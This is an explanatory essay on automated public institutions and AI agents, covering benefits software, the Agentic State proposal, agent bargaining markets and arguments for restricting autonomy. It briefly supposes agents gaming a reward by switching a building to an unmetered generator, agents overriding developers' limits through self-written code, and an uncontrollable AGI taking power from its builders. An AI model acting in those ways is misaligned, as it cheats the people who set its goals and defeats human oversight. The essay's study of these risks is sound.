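# Automated institutions for collective benefit: the case for building them, and the conditions under which people keep control

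## What an automated institution is, and what it means for people to control it

An automated institution is a standing arrangement that allocates, decides or enforces for many people, and in which machines carry out most of the steps. A benefits office whose software grants or refuses claims is one, and so is a network of roadside cameras and computers that issues speeding fines. Governments have been building such arrangements since the 1960s, at first with software that followed fixed rules. Since 2025 they and private firms have also been handing work to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as databases and web browsers. A person sets the agent's goal but not each step.

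People disagree about whether anyone can design these institutions to serve the public, what would keep them answerable, and when using them is safer than restricting them. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people mean different things by "automated", "control" and "benefit".

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a usable definition of automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the FAA's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. This definition doesn't require AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that simple rule-following programs raise many of the same ethical and political problems as neural networks. He uses "automatic authorities" to mean any computational systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what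 those others may know, what they may have and what options they face. The term includes search engines and social media feeds as well as systems in public offices.

### Four degrees of automation

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses four levels, from pure assistance to a system with no human in the loop. Four levels are also enough for institutions, and they differ mainly in when a person looks at a case.

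| Degree | Who settles a case | When a person looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An official, with the machine's output to hand | Always, before deciding |
| Approval | The machine, once an official agrees | Always, but with the answer already filled in |
| Intervention | The machine | Only if someone objects or the software passes the case on |
| Mandate | The machine, which also chooses how to go about the work | Afterwards, in samples and totals |

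*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) describes how the Dutch office for student grants covered much of this range in about thirty years. Before the office had computers, its officials had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the office installed its first computers, which stored records and printed the officers' decisions. This was a little short of advice, since the computers proposed nothing. But each step that the office automated forced it to standardise the step before. Printed letters needed a template, the template needed fixed categories, and fixed categories needed a standard method of assessment and a standard set of data.

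By the early 1980s the office had reached approval, with the computer proposing decisions that officers could accept or reject. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, the officers pressed a button. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 moved the office to intervention. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear too, because applicants entered their own data. The remaining staff looked after the system and its links to other agencies' records, such as the tax authority's income data.

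Intervention can also begin with the software, when it refers a case to an official. Trelleborg, a Swedish town of 40,000, automated decisions on financial aid in 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) reports that a caseworker meets every new applicant in person. The applicant must then reapply each month, and the software compares the new figures with the previous month's and with records from seven agencies. If the person's situation has changed significantly, the software stops and forwards the case to a caseworker. In 2020 it was handling about a third of reapplications, each in under a minute, whereas a decision could previously take two days. Other Swedish towns stay closer to approval. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes software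 that does part of the investigation and submits a proposal, which social workers may then review. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that around 10 percent of Swedish municipalities use such software.

Neither the Dutch office nor Trelleborg gave its software a mandate, because the software followed rules that people had written in advance. Under a mandate, a benefits office would tell an agent, for example, to pay every eligible claimant within five days and stay within a budget. The agent would decide which records to request, whom to question and which files to check more closely. Officials would read monthly figures and a sample of cases.

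The technology for trying this now exists. A working group of government officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed it in *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026). According to the report, agentic systems generally consist of several coordinated agents that break an objective into tasks, use other software and work for long periods with minimal supervision. The group thinks these capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, though it takes that judgement from a 2025 paper.

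An office can partly choose how far it automates. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They argue that developers can set this level separately from the agent's capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. So an office can buy a better system and still review as many cases as before. The Dutch history suggests that staying at the same level takes some effort, though, because by the time each new step came up, the office had already rearranged its work to suit it.

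### Effective and nominal control

An official who looks at every case may still control very little. Effective control is people's practical ability to set a system's purpose, see what it does, contest its decisions, and stop or replace it. Nominal control is formal authority without the information, time, skill or power to use it. The button-pressing grants officers of the early 1980s were formally responsible for every application, but their control was close to nominal.

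Parliament formally sets the purpose, but statutes leave terms vague, and whoever writes the software has to make them exact. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in the Dutch office moved from the caseworkers to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts. When the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, they had to choose one reading, and the administrative court did not accept it.

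Finding out what a system does can be hard even with the law on one's side. Simon Vinge, chief economist of a Swedish union for professionals, asked Trelleborg in June 2018 how its software reached decisions. After he complained to the parliamentary ombudsman in September 2019, he received some screenshots and a flow chart. A journalist, Freddi Ramel, went to court for the source code and won, but Vinge concluded that having the code changed nothing. AlgorithmWatch found 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some apparently out of use. Although the software was simple and rule-based, AlgorithmWatch could not interpret the rules with any certainty without the data the program worked on.

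To contest a decision, a person needs to reach somebody who has the authority to change it for the reason given. Before 1990, the public prosecutor in the Netherlands could reduce a traffic fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Under the system introduced that year, drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law no longer allowed a reduction for this reason.

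The power to stop or replace a system depends on having something to put in its place. After 1986 the Dutch grants agency kept a few assessors, in its objections department. They could hardly have processed every application by hand, so switching off the computer would in effect have stopped the grants.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider control by a single supervisor. Human oversight means that a person reviews a machine's decisions and is able to change them. They consider it effective if that person has causal power over the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, has self-control, and has intentions that fit the role. They call choices that only seem to influence the system "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or acting in a workplace that disregards the supervisor's actions by default.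 These conditions for effective oversight are demanding, and people often review machines badly. But a supervisor could meet all of them and still have no say in the institution's purpose, so effective control over an institution has to include setting its purpose.

The degree of automation is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have. Staff can be powerless even when an official approves every decision. An office that works by mandate could remain under effective control, provided it reports its figures honestly, its appeals change outcomes and it can still run without the agent.

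### Control by whom?

"People are in control" can mean that some people control the system, or that the people it affects do. In a benefits system, a minister and a software team may set the purpose, read every log, overrule any decision and replace the whole system at will, while claimants can do none of this. The Dutch agency that collected traffic fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice, because its founders did not think the people it fined should be able to approach it.

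For Lazar, who holds power depends on whether any people are in control. If those who design or deploy a system keep effective control of it, they hold the power. If its behaviour derives from its own learning and it operates at a speed and scale beyond their control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. He also looks at how strongly the power can affect each person subject to it, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are subject to it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, had already argued that computational systems increase all three, since they let fewer people make a bigger difference to more choices in more lives.

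A safeguard such as a better off-switch helps a ministry keep control of its benefits system, but it helps claimants only if they have some power over the ministry, through elections, courts or organisations that speak for them.

### What "collective benefit" can mean

Collective benefit can mean that total gains from an institution exceed total losses, that the worst off gain, or that those affected would agree to it. An institution can meet one of these standards and fail another.

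Suppose a benefits office with 10,000 claimants replaces its caseworkers with software. The software pays 9,900 of them sooner, which is worth €40 to each, and wrongly refuses 100 people with irregular incomes, at a cost of €2,000 each. Judged by total gain, it succeeds, because the gains of €396,000 exceed the losses of €200,000 by €196,000. If people with irregular incomes are also the poorest claimants, it fails the worst off. Whether claimants would agree to the change depends on what they know when asked. A claimant who faced the same 1 in 100 risk as everyone else could expect to come out €19.60 ahead and might well accept. Claimants with irregular incomes who know that the risk falls on them would have good reason to refuse.

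The verdicts agree if the office finds its errors and repays them in full, since the gains would cover the repayments and leave €196,000. But the office will find many of those errors only if the people it refused can contest the refusal. So the case for benefit, in two of its three senses, depends on control by the people affected.

Real figures can be ambiguous in the same way. Trelleborg's payments of financial aid fell after it introduced the software and moved staff to other work. Taxpayers gained, and so did claimants if payments fell because they had found jobs. But the lower total is also consistent with the new procedure having discouraged people who were entitled to help, in which case the saving came at the expense of the poorest residents.

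### Corporations, bureaucracies and markets as precedents

People have long lived under institutions that follow rules and that no single person directs. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an automaton, an "artificial man" stronger than the people who make it up. It was supposed to work whether the person in charge was clever or a fool. Runciman credits states and corporations with much of the wealth and long life of the past two centuries, but also blames them for global wars and colonial exploitation.

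In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group AI models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies. All of these condense what many people know into something simpler that others can act on. A buyer can act on a price, for example, without knowing how the product was made. But the price leaves some things out, such as the harm from carbon emissions, unless a government adds a tax. The older technologies became tolerable partly through further institutions, such as libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulators, and Farrell and colleagues stress that these took concerted and sustained effort to establish. Any optimism about automated institutions that rests on these precedents has to take that effort into account.

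In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as intelligent agents. This may not matter much for a benefits office, because software that requests records, weighs them and issues payments is doing an official's work whether or not it is an intelligent agent.

The comparison fails in another respect, because corporations, bureaucracies and markets have so far needed people to run them. When the Swedish town of Kungsbacka adopted Trelleborg's model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. An office that depends on social workers has to take notice of that, but software does not resign. Runciman observes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this. If they do, they may weaken implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because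 they need people's work, taxes, service or consent.

Opinion on automated institutions divides roughly four ways. Some people want to build them deliberately because they expect well-designed ones to serve the public better than present offices do; *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) even calls the shift to automated authorities inevitable as well as potentially desirable. Others would restrict automation and leave important decisions to people, who can judge individual cases and answer for their decisions. A third group fears that people will gradually lose control through many small replacements, each of them sensible, even if every system does exactly what its makers intended. A fourth group thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on who owns and commands the systems, since the same software can serve a whole population or a handful of people.

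## The case for building automated institutions on purpose

Advocates of deliberately building automated institutions argue that machines could decide consistently where officials are scarce or corrupt. They also expect software agents to make it much easier for people to bargain and act together. Many of them also think automation will come whatever governments do, so the public should design it. The three arguments are independent, and each has its own weakness.

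### Scarce officials and varied cases

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, makes the capacity argument most fully. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia who now advises Ukraine's government. The paper describes "trillions lost in misallocated resources, unmet needs, and institutional failure". Even in Estonia, redesigning public services by hand around events such as the birth of a child has cost millions of euros, and the redesigned services still fail people in unusual situations, such as a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from home and has nowhere secure to live. Staff are also getting harder to find. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project to let software deal directly with government systems,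 cites the country's shrinking working-age population.

On corruption, Ilves and colleagues argue that fully logged decisions leave officials less room to abuse their discretion. The Dutch official who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew might have hesitated if he had been required to record his reason.

The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), helps to explain why understaffed offices treat unusual cases badly. According to this law, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to correct. Suppose a benefits office wants every claimant to end up with €1,000 a month. Claimants' own incomes take twelve values, from €0 to €550 in steps of €50, but the office has only four payment rates.

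| Claimant's own income | Payment | Income after payment |
|---|---|---|
| €0, €50 or €100 | €950 | €950, €1,000 or €1,050 |
| €150, €200 or €250 | €800 | €950, €1,000 or €1,050 |
| €300, €350 or €400 | €650 | €950, €1,000 or €1,050 |
| €450, €500 or €550 | €500 | €950, €1,000 or €1,050 |

However the office sets its four rates, at least one must apply to three or more of the twelve incomes, and those claimants end up with different amounts. The office therefore can't get below 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different results. With twelve rates, it could bring everyone to €1,000.

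An office with too few responses for the cases it handles can hire more people, or it can treat different cases as if they were the same, as the Dutch grants office did when it introduced fixed categories. Ilves and colleagues think agents could avoid both by putting together a service for each person at almost no extra cost. Ashby's law gives only the minimum range of responses an office needs, though. An office with twelve rates can still pay the wrong one, and somebody has to decide on amounts such as the €1,000.

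Extra capacity may also fill up quickly. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, expect agents to make government services easier to reach, and warn that measures against the resulting surges in demand could make access less fair. If an office halves the time it spends on each application and applications double, its total workload stays the same. Corruption can also shift to the people who write the software. When they hold the discretion, as they came to in the Dutch office, a bribe to one of them could affect thousands of cases. The log then helps only if someone outside the office can read it and act on it.

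### Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, tried to apply Ashby's law to a national economy. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was nationalising companies faster than it could find people to manage them, and Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited Beer to help. Beer thought no ministry in Santiago could have as many responses as the factories had problems, so the factories should solve most problems themselves and pass on only the ones they couldn't.

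Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes what the team built. Telex machines connected factories to the capital, and managers sent in figures on matters such as output, raw materials and absenteeism. A program called Cyberstride searched the figures for unusual changes. It was supposed to warn the factory first, and alert the next level of management only if the problem continued beyond an agreed time. The team also worked on a simulator of the economy, which remained experimental, and built a prototype operations room with seven chairs and wall displays. The government never ran the economy from this room.

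Cybersyn's telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used it to find out where goods were short and which trucks were still available. This is decent evidence that fast communication helped the government through the strike. It is much weaker evidence for automation, because people read the messages and made the decisions, which puts Cybersyn near the advice end of the scale from advice to mandate.

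The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. It had run for less than two years, during strikes, high inflation and American economic pressure, so nobody can say whether it would have improved production. It does show that a country with very little computing power could build such a network quickly, but not whether the factories would have kept their autonomy, because a more controlling government could have used the same figures to give them orders. The strike also makes it hard to call the network a collective benefit without taking sides. Allende's supporters could see it as a way to keep people fed, and the truck owners as a way for the government to defeat them.

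### What the Agentic State would delegate

Ilves and colleagues want machines to do far more than Beer wanted them to. Their white paper divides government into ten "layers". Four (data, leadership, workforce and technology) are mostly things a government would have to prepare. In the other six, agents would take over work that officials do now.

| Function | What agents would do |
|---|---|
| Public services | Assemble a service for each person, and approach people who haven't applied |
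| Casework | Decide routine permits, licences and benefit claims, and refer unusual cases to officials |
| Crisis response | Raise alert levels, send out repair teams and answer the first calls for help |
| Compliance | Check firms' live data and certify whether they are following the rules |
| Rule-making | Adjust thresholds and requirements to meet goals that legislators set |
| Procurement | Recommend how to buy, and negotiate with suppliers' agents |

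Each agent that handles casework would have a mandate. One might have to approve 90 percent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another would process routine benefit claims with over 97 percent accuracy. Even at 97 percent, an office that handles 100,000 claims a year would get 3,000 wrong.

The proposal for rule-making is the most radical. Legislators would set broad goals, and agents would change the detailed rules "with limited or no human intervention". In environmental protection or finance, a public agent might negotiate with companies' agents. A city could tell its agent to minimize the total cost of bringing particulate pollution below the level that harms health.

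For rule-making, Ilves and colleagues ask for four safeguards. The agent must log the reasoning behind every decision. People must be able to contest or override high-risk decisions while the system is running. The law must tie each agent to a responsible person or institution. Services must keep publishing their error rates, fairness and quality after launch. The white paper also calls for a register of authorised agents that records what each may do and includes a switch to stop it. Governments could rent computing power from companies, but the rules in code, the audits, the appeals and the off-switches would have to stay publicly owned.

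These ideas have support in government. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, wrote in the October 2025 successor to the white paper that AI should be "the foundation of public administration", as Defense One (2025) reported. In June 2026 the Estonian Government announced in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) that it would develop identities for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. This comes close to the safeguard that ties each agent to someone responsible. The Inter-American Development Bank takes a similar view of delegation in *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), but thinks governments first need to redesign their processes and build the capacity to govern agents.

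That preparation may be the hard part. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) find that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, whereas agents need continuous supervision. An approval from January is of little use if the agent has changed its methods by March. Ilves and colleagues also leave open whether the "right to a human" should be absolute, or whether people should have to accept a longer wait or some "threshold cost" to use it. If claimants have to pay to reach an official, many of the 3,000 people with wrong decisions may not try.

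### Bargains that are too expensive today

The second argument starts from an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. When a factory's smoke or a bar's music harms the neighbours, governments usually respond with a ban, a limit or a tax. Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved could make a private deal that left both sides better off than either a ban or no restrictions. In practice, the transaction costs, which are the costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, are too high.

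Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could cut these costs enough to make such deals routine. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that negotiates for them based on their preferences. If your child has asthma, your agent would charge a high price for letting a diesel truck into your street, and the truck's agent would pay or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, the agents would drop their prices at once.

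A hypothetical land-use dispute shows how lower bargaining costs can make a deal worthwhile. A developer would gain €300,000 from a tall building on a street with 50 households. Forty households would each lose the equivalent of €2,000, and the 10 in its shadow €10,000 each, for a total of €180,000. A deal could therefore create €120,000 of net benefit. But if meetings and lawyers cost €3,000 per household, bargaining costs €150,000, which is more than the deal would create. If agents can bargain for €20 per household, the total is €1,000 and €119,000 of the benefit remains.

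Even when negotiating takes little effort, a household can still demand €100,000 because it knows the developer needs everyone's consent. To prevent this, Krier proposes a "bargaining club", in which each household privately enters the lowest sum it would accept and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because every household gets the same clearing price, a household gains nothing by exaggerating and risks losing the deal.

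That works less well on this street. A single price that satisfies every household has to be at least €10,000, which comes to €500,000 for all 50 and prevents a deal worth making. It also gives the households with the highest minimums some influence over the price. If the developer instead pays each household the minimum it states, the total can be as low as €180,000, but every household has a reason to exaggerate its minimum.

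To deal with holdouts, Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim. At 2 percent, a household that claimed €100,000 would owe €2,000 a year, compared with €200 for an honest claim of €10,000. Another remedy would make a group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose by it, such as future tenants. These might well work, but someone needs the power to collect the money, which makes the arrangement look more like local government than private bargaining.

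Bargaining also starts from existing rights and wealth. If the developer has a right to build, the households have to pay to stop it, and if they have a right to object, the developer has to pay them. Only a law can settle who has which right. Poorer people will tend to accept less money for the same harm. Krier's answer is to let agents switch to equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, although people would still have to agree on which matters those are. He also acknowledges, crediting the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to use it later.

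Others share Krier's expectation that transaction costs will fall. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that they will fall dramatically, but that the results will depend partly on whether agents can work across competing platforms. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Field trials are modest so far. In Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, an experiment partly inspired by Krier's essay, agents will propose dinners and negotiate community decisions for people attending an event.

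### Markets built for agents

If agents bargain for everybody, somebody has to decide what sort of market they bargain in. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In one of its examples, two people's assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for credits, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

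They describe these economies by origin and by permeability. An economy is emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents, and intentional if someone designs it for a purpose. Permeability is the extent to which the agents' markets and the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be useless, because nobody could get anything out of it. At the other extreme, an emergent and fully permeable agent economy is just agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

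Tomašev and colleagues expect that extreme to arise by default, and it worries them. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices that many researchers blame on automated trading. In a permeable economy, a similar failure among agents could reach people's wages and savings. A designer could reduce the risk by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. But no single company or government can set permeability for everyone. A bank that keeps its agents in a separate market achieves little if all its competitors connect theirs to the wider economy.

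Intentional design could also make the markets fairer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an auction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same amount of a special currency. Suppose there are 12 hours of computing time and 8 priority slots for running urgent tasks, and Ana's and Ben's agents have 100 credits each. The price settles at 10 credits for each hour or slot. Ana's agent buys 10 hours, and Ben's buys 2 hours and all 8 slots. Each could have bought the other's bundle for the same 100 credits but preferred their own, so the result passes Dworkin's "envy test".

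Giving rich and poor the same budget deals with one of the problems in Krier's scheme, but it doesn't make their agents equally good. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals, and they accept that such assistants may also bid better. If Ben's agent misunderstands what he needs, equal credits won't help him much. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) treats unequal access to agents as a new source of power over other people, partly because someone with many good agents can delegate much more. People who have no agent, or don't want one, need some other way to be heard. The designers would also have to check that each account belongs to a different person, so that nobody can claim several budgets under false names.

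Tomašev and colleagues call the other use of an intentional market a "mission economy". Agents earn the currency by contributing to a public goal, and the market passes credit along to every agent whose work helped. They suggest trying it on small problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing out water in a farming district. They think agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because agents' motives are simpler and a designer can set their rewards directly.

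Their evidence for missions is thin, as they partly admit, and they cite critics who object that mission-oriented policies oversimplify goals, favour control from above, listen to too few groups, pick winners and cause unintended harm. In human economies, such policies have yet to deliver in many areas. Agents may also find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. If the campus pays for lower metered consumption, an agent could earn credits by switching a building to a diesel generator that has no meter. Programs would monitor the market and freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would see only the most difficult or serious cases. These safeguards depend heavily on principles for governing whole populations of agents, which are still at an early stage.

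### Does automation come anyway?

Tomašev and colleagues describe the challenge as "not whether to create this ecosystem, but how to architect it". Ilves and colleagues think the changes they describe "may well be inevitable" if government is to keep serving the public. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* (2025), a trade-press summary of the October successor paper, reports a warning that delay would let private companies fill the gaps and leave governments with systems that others had designed for commercial ends.

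According to DemocracySpot, a blog on technology and government, accountants already log in to government tax portals with their clients' credentials, without any formal system of delegation. Agents could do the same for anyone. If an office refuses to deal with agents openly, they can pose as the applicants.

Still, "it comes anyway" is a forecast, and these works do little to establish it. Tomašev and colleagues call their default path an assumption, and Ilves and colleagues exclude forecasts and timelines from their white paper. A government would find it very hard to stop people from using agents to fill in forms, and should probably plan for that. But a ministry or parliament chooses whether to let an agent decide what happens to the forms. The flood of applications may put pressure on them to automate, but they could also simplify the rules or hire more staff. If officials assume automation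 is inevitable, they may overlook those options and so help make the forecast true.

The choice between public and private design is also less stark than this argument suggests. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that companies have strong reasons to build most of the protocols agents need, such as secure ways to delegate payments, and that governments need to step in only in limited cases. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, by contrast, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents controlled by the big platforms to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want agents that answer to their users, with public access to computing power and models, open standards and market regulation, but they don't propose that the state run everyone's agent. A country could do all this and still keep officials in charge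 of benefits. Whether restricting automation would be safer is a separate question, which people who argue that automation is inevitable tend to skip.

### Whose aims the designers would build in

The most serious objection to deliberate design is that the designers' aims may not be the public's. An agent that has to approve 90 percent of permits within ten days will serve applicants, but the neighbours may care more about the other 10 percent, or about having more than ten days to object. Public ownership doesn't solve this, because a minister may want a benefits agent mainly to reduce spending. All four safeguards for rule-making could work perfectly while the agent pursued that goal.

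Krier's scheme tries to avoid the problem by giving each person an agent, so that no planner has to choose the goals. The choice then moves to the people who build the agents and write the market's rules. Kapoor and colleagues' worry about platforms applies here, since an assistant from a company that also sells advertising may not bargain only for its user. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people will choose public missions through consensus and democratic processes. That is a large assumption, given how much people disagree about pollution limits and new buildings.

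Advocates reasonably reply that present offices also pursue aims the public never chose. A caseworker's prejudice can go unrecorded for decades, whereas an agent with a mandate needs an explicit target, which people can argue about if the office publishes it. This is a real advantage, although it favours goals that are easy to measure, such as days and euros. Tomašev and colleagues recommend gradual trials that go ahead only with the support of everyone who has a stake in them. Such a trial would test the designers' aims, as long as the people running it were prepared to stop when residents said no.

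## The case for restricting automation and keeping decisions with people

Supporters of restriction doubt that an office would stop a trial just because residents said no, since by then it would have bought the software and moved its caseworkers to other jobs. They think some decisions should stay with people from the start, for four main reasons.

### Why a person should decide

Even if a machine could settle custody disputes as accurately as a good judge, many people would still want the judge. They think a parent who may lose a child is entitled to have a person listen, weigh the arguments and answer for the result. If the state owes the parent that hearing, software can't replace it, however accurate it is. A person can also recognise a good reason that nobody wrote into the rules, as Dutch prosecutors could with traffic fines before 1990. The argument for keeping a person in charge of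 the decision is strong for custody, prison and perhaps the loss of a family's only income. It is weaker for a student grant, where most applicants would probably rather have the money sooner.

Automation can also leave nobody responsible for a decision. When a caseworker refuses a claim, the claimant can ask her why, and her manager can discipline her. When software refuses it, the decision involves a minister who set the savings target, a company that wrote the program, an office that bought it and a clerk who posted the letter. Each can truthfully deny having refused the claim. A law could fix part of this by making the office liable for every wrong refusal, whoever caused it. The claimant would then get the money, but perhaps not an explanation from anyone who had considered the case.

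Software also repeats its errors. If 5 percent of claimants have irregular incomes, a caseworker who handles 20 claims a day and refuses all such claimants because she misreads the rule on irregular income will wrongly refuse 20 people in 20 working days. Software that handles 2,000 claims a day and makes the same mistake will wrongly refuse 2,000 people in that time. The same work would take 100 caseworkers, who might make as many mistakes in total. But they would make different mistakes, so a claimant who appealed might reach someone who read the rule correctly. Software has the advantage that one correction fixes the rule for everyone, but the number of people wrongly refused before then depends largely on how soon someone notices the error.

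Authority given to software is also hard to take back. An office that has lost its caseworkers can hardly switch the software off, and the Dutch grants agency was in this position after 1986. In the extreme case, called lock-in, nobody can bear the consequences of reversing the arrangement. A government that waits can still automate next year, but it may be unable to go back once it has automated. But waiting harms claimants who go months without money.

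### Four kinds of restriction

A government can restrict automation in at least four ways, and a benefits office could use any of them.

| Restriction | Example in a benefits office | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automating a function | Software may play no part in judging whether a claimant lied | Officials must investigate every suspicion themselves |
| Required human decision | Software may prepare the file, but a caseworker decides each refusal | People with doubtful claims wait longer |
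| Limit on speed or scale | Software may refuse at most 50 claims a day | A backlog grows when many claims are invalid |
| Halt until conditions are met | Software may refuse nobody until an independent test finds its error rate below 1 percent | A good system stands idle during the test |

With the limit of 50 refusals a day, the faulty software could wrongly refuse at most 1,000 people in 20 days instead of 2,000. That would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should have considered each case. The effect of a halt depends heavily on the test that systems must pass. If no system could pass, the halt is a ban, and if the software's supplier designs the test, the halt may restrict very little.

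### Mitchell and colleagues on fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that developers should not build agents that write and run new code. They grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces an output, such as a summary of a claim. At higher levels, it chooses which path the program takes, or which tools to run and with what inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only the functions its developers provided. An agent that can write and run code beyond those functions is "fully autonomous".

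Their argument has three premises:

- **Risk grows as people give up control.** One wrong choice of tool can lead to a series of further errors, and steps that are harmless separately can do damage together.
- **Writing code removes an important protection.** Developers can stop a multi-step agent from contacting outsiders, for example, because they control the code it can reach. An agent that writes its own code may create openings they did not foresee, or override their limits.
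- **Full autonomy has no clear benefit.** Semi-autonomous systems can give people much of the help they want while leaving them some control.

Mitchell and colleagues reached these conclusions by reviewing products, research and news reports, and sorting the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They did not measure how often the harms occur. They also found that some benefits, including efficiency, can grow with autonomy, so the third premise is a judgement about the balance of benefits and risks.

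Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a decision that nobody can reverse, but a weaker reason to have one approve every benefit payment, since an office can correct those later.

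They leave it somewhat unclear which agents are unacceptable. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. A programming agent that works inside a sealed test environment is therefore acceptable under the definition but not under the scale.

Either way, Mitchell and colleagues leave room for a lot of automation. They would probably permit a multi-step agent with a mandate to pay benefits claims within five days, if officials could override it. Ilves and colleagues propose agents that adjust regulations. Such an agent could do this without writing any code, so the ban wouldn't cover it, though Mitchell and colleagues would want meaningful human oversight.

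### Aguirre's limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) worries that AI systems may soon become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Modern AI systems learn how to reach a goal instead of following written instructions, so nobody can reliably predict what they will do. Aguirre concludes that people could not control a system far more capable than themselves, and that it would take power from whoever built it. He thinks many dangers would remain even if the system did what its makers wanted, because a few companies could absorb much of the economy.

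The argument depends mostly on the claim about control, which nobody can test directly before such a system exists. Aguirre concedes that the formal results behind the claim are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. But he argues that "Tool AI", meaning controllable systems that lack the full combination, could provide almost everything people want from AGI. If he is right about Tool AI, people would lose fairly little by waiting, though he admits that some medical advances would take longer.

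Aguirre would have governments cap the computing that goes into any AI output at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second, though they could adjust both figures. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. They would also need a licence, based on evidence of safety, before building the most capable systems. Courts could order dangerous work to stop. Aguirre prefers to stop a system before it is built, because he expects enormous pressure to use anything that was expensive to build.

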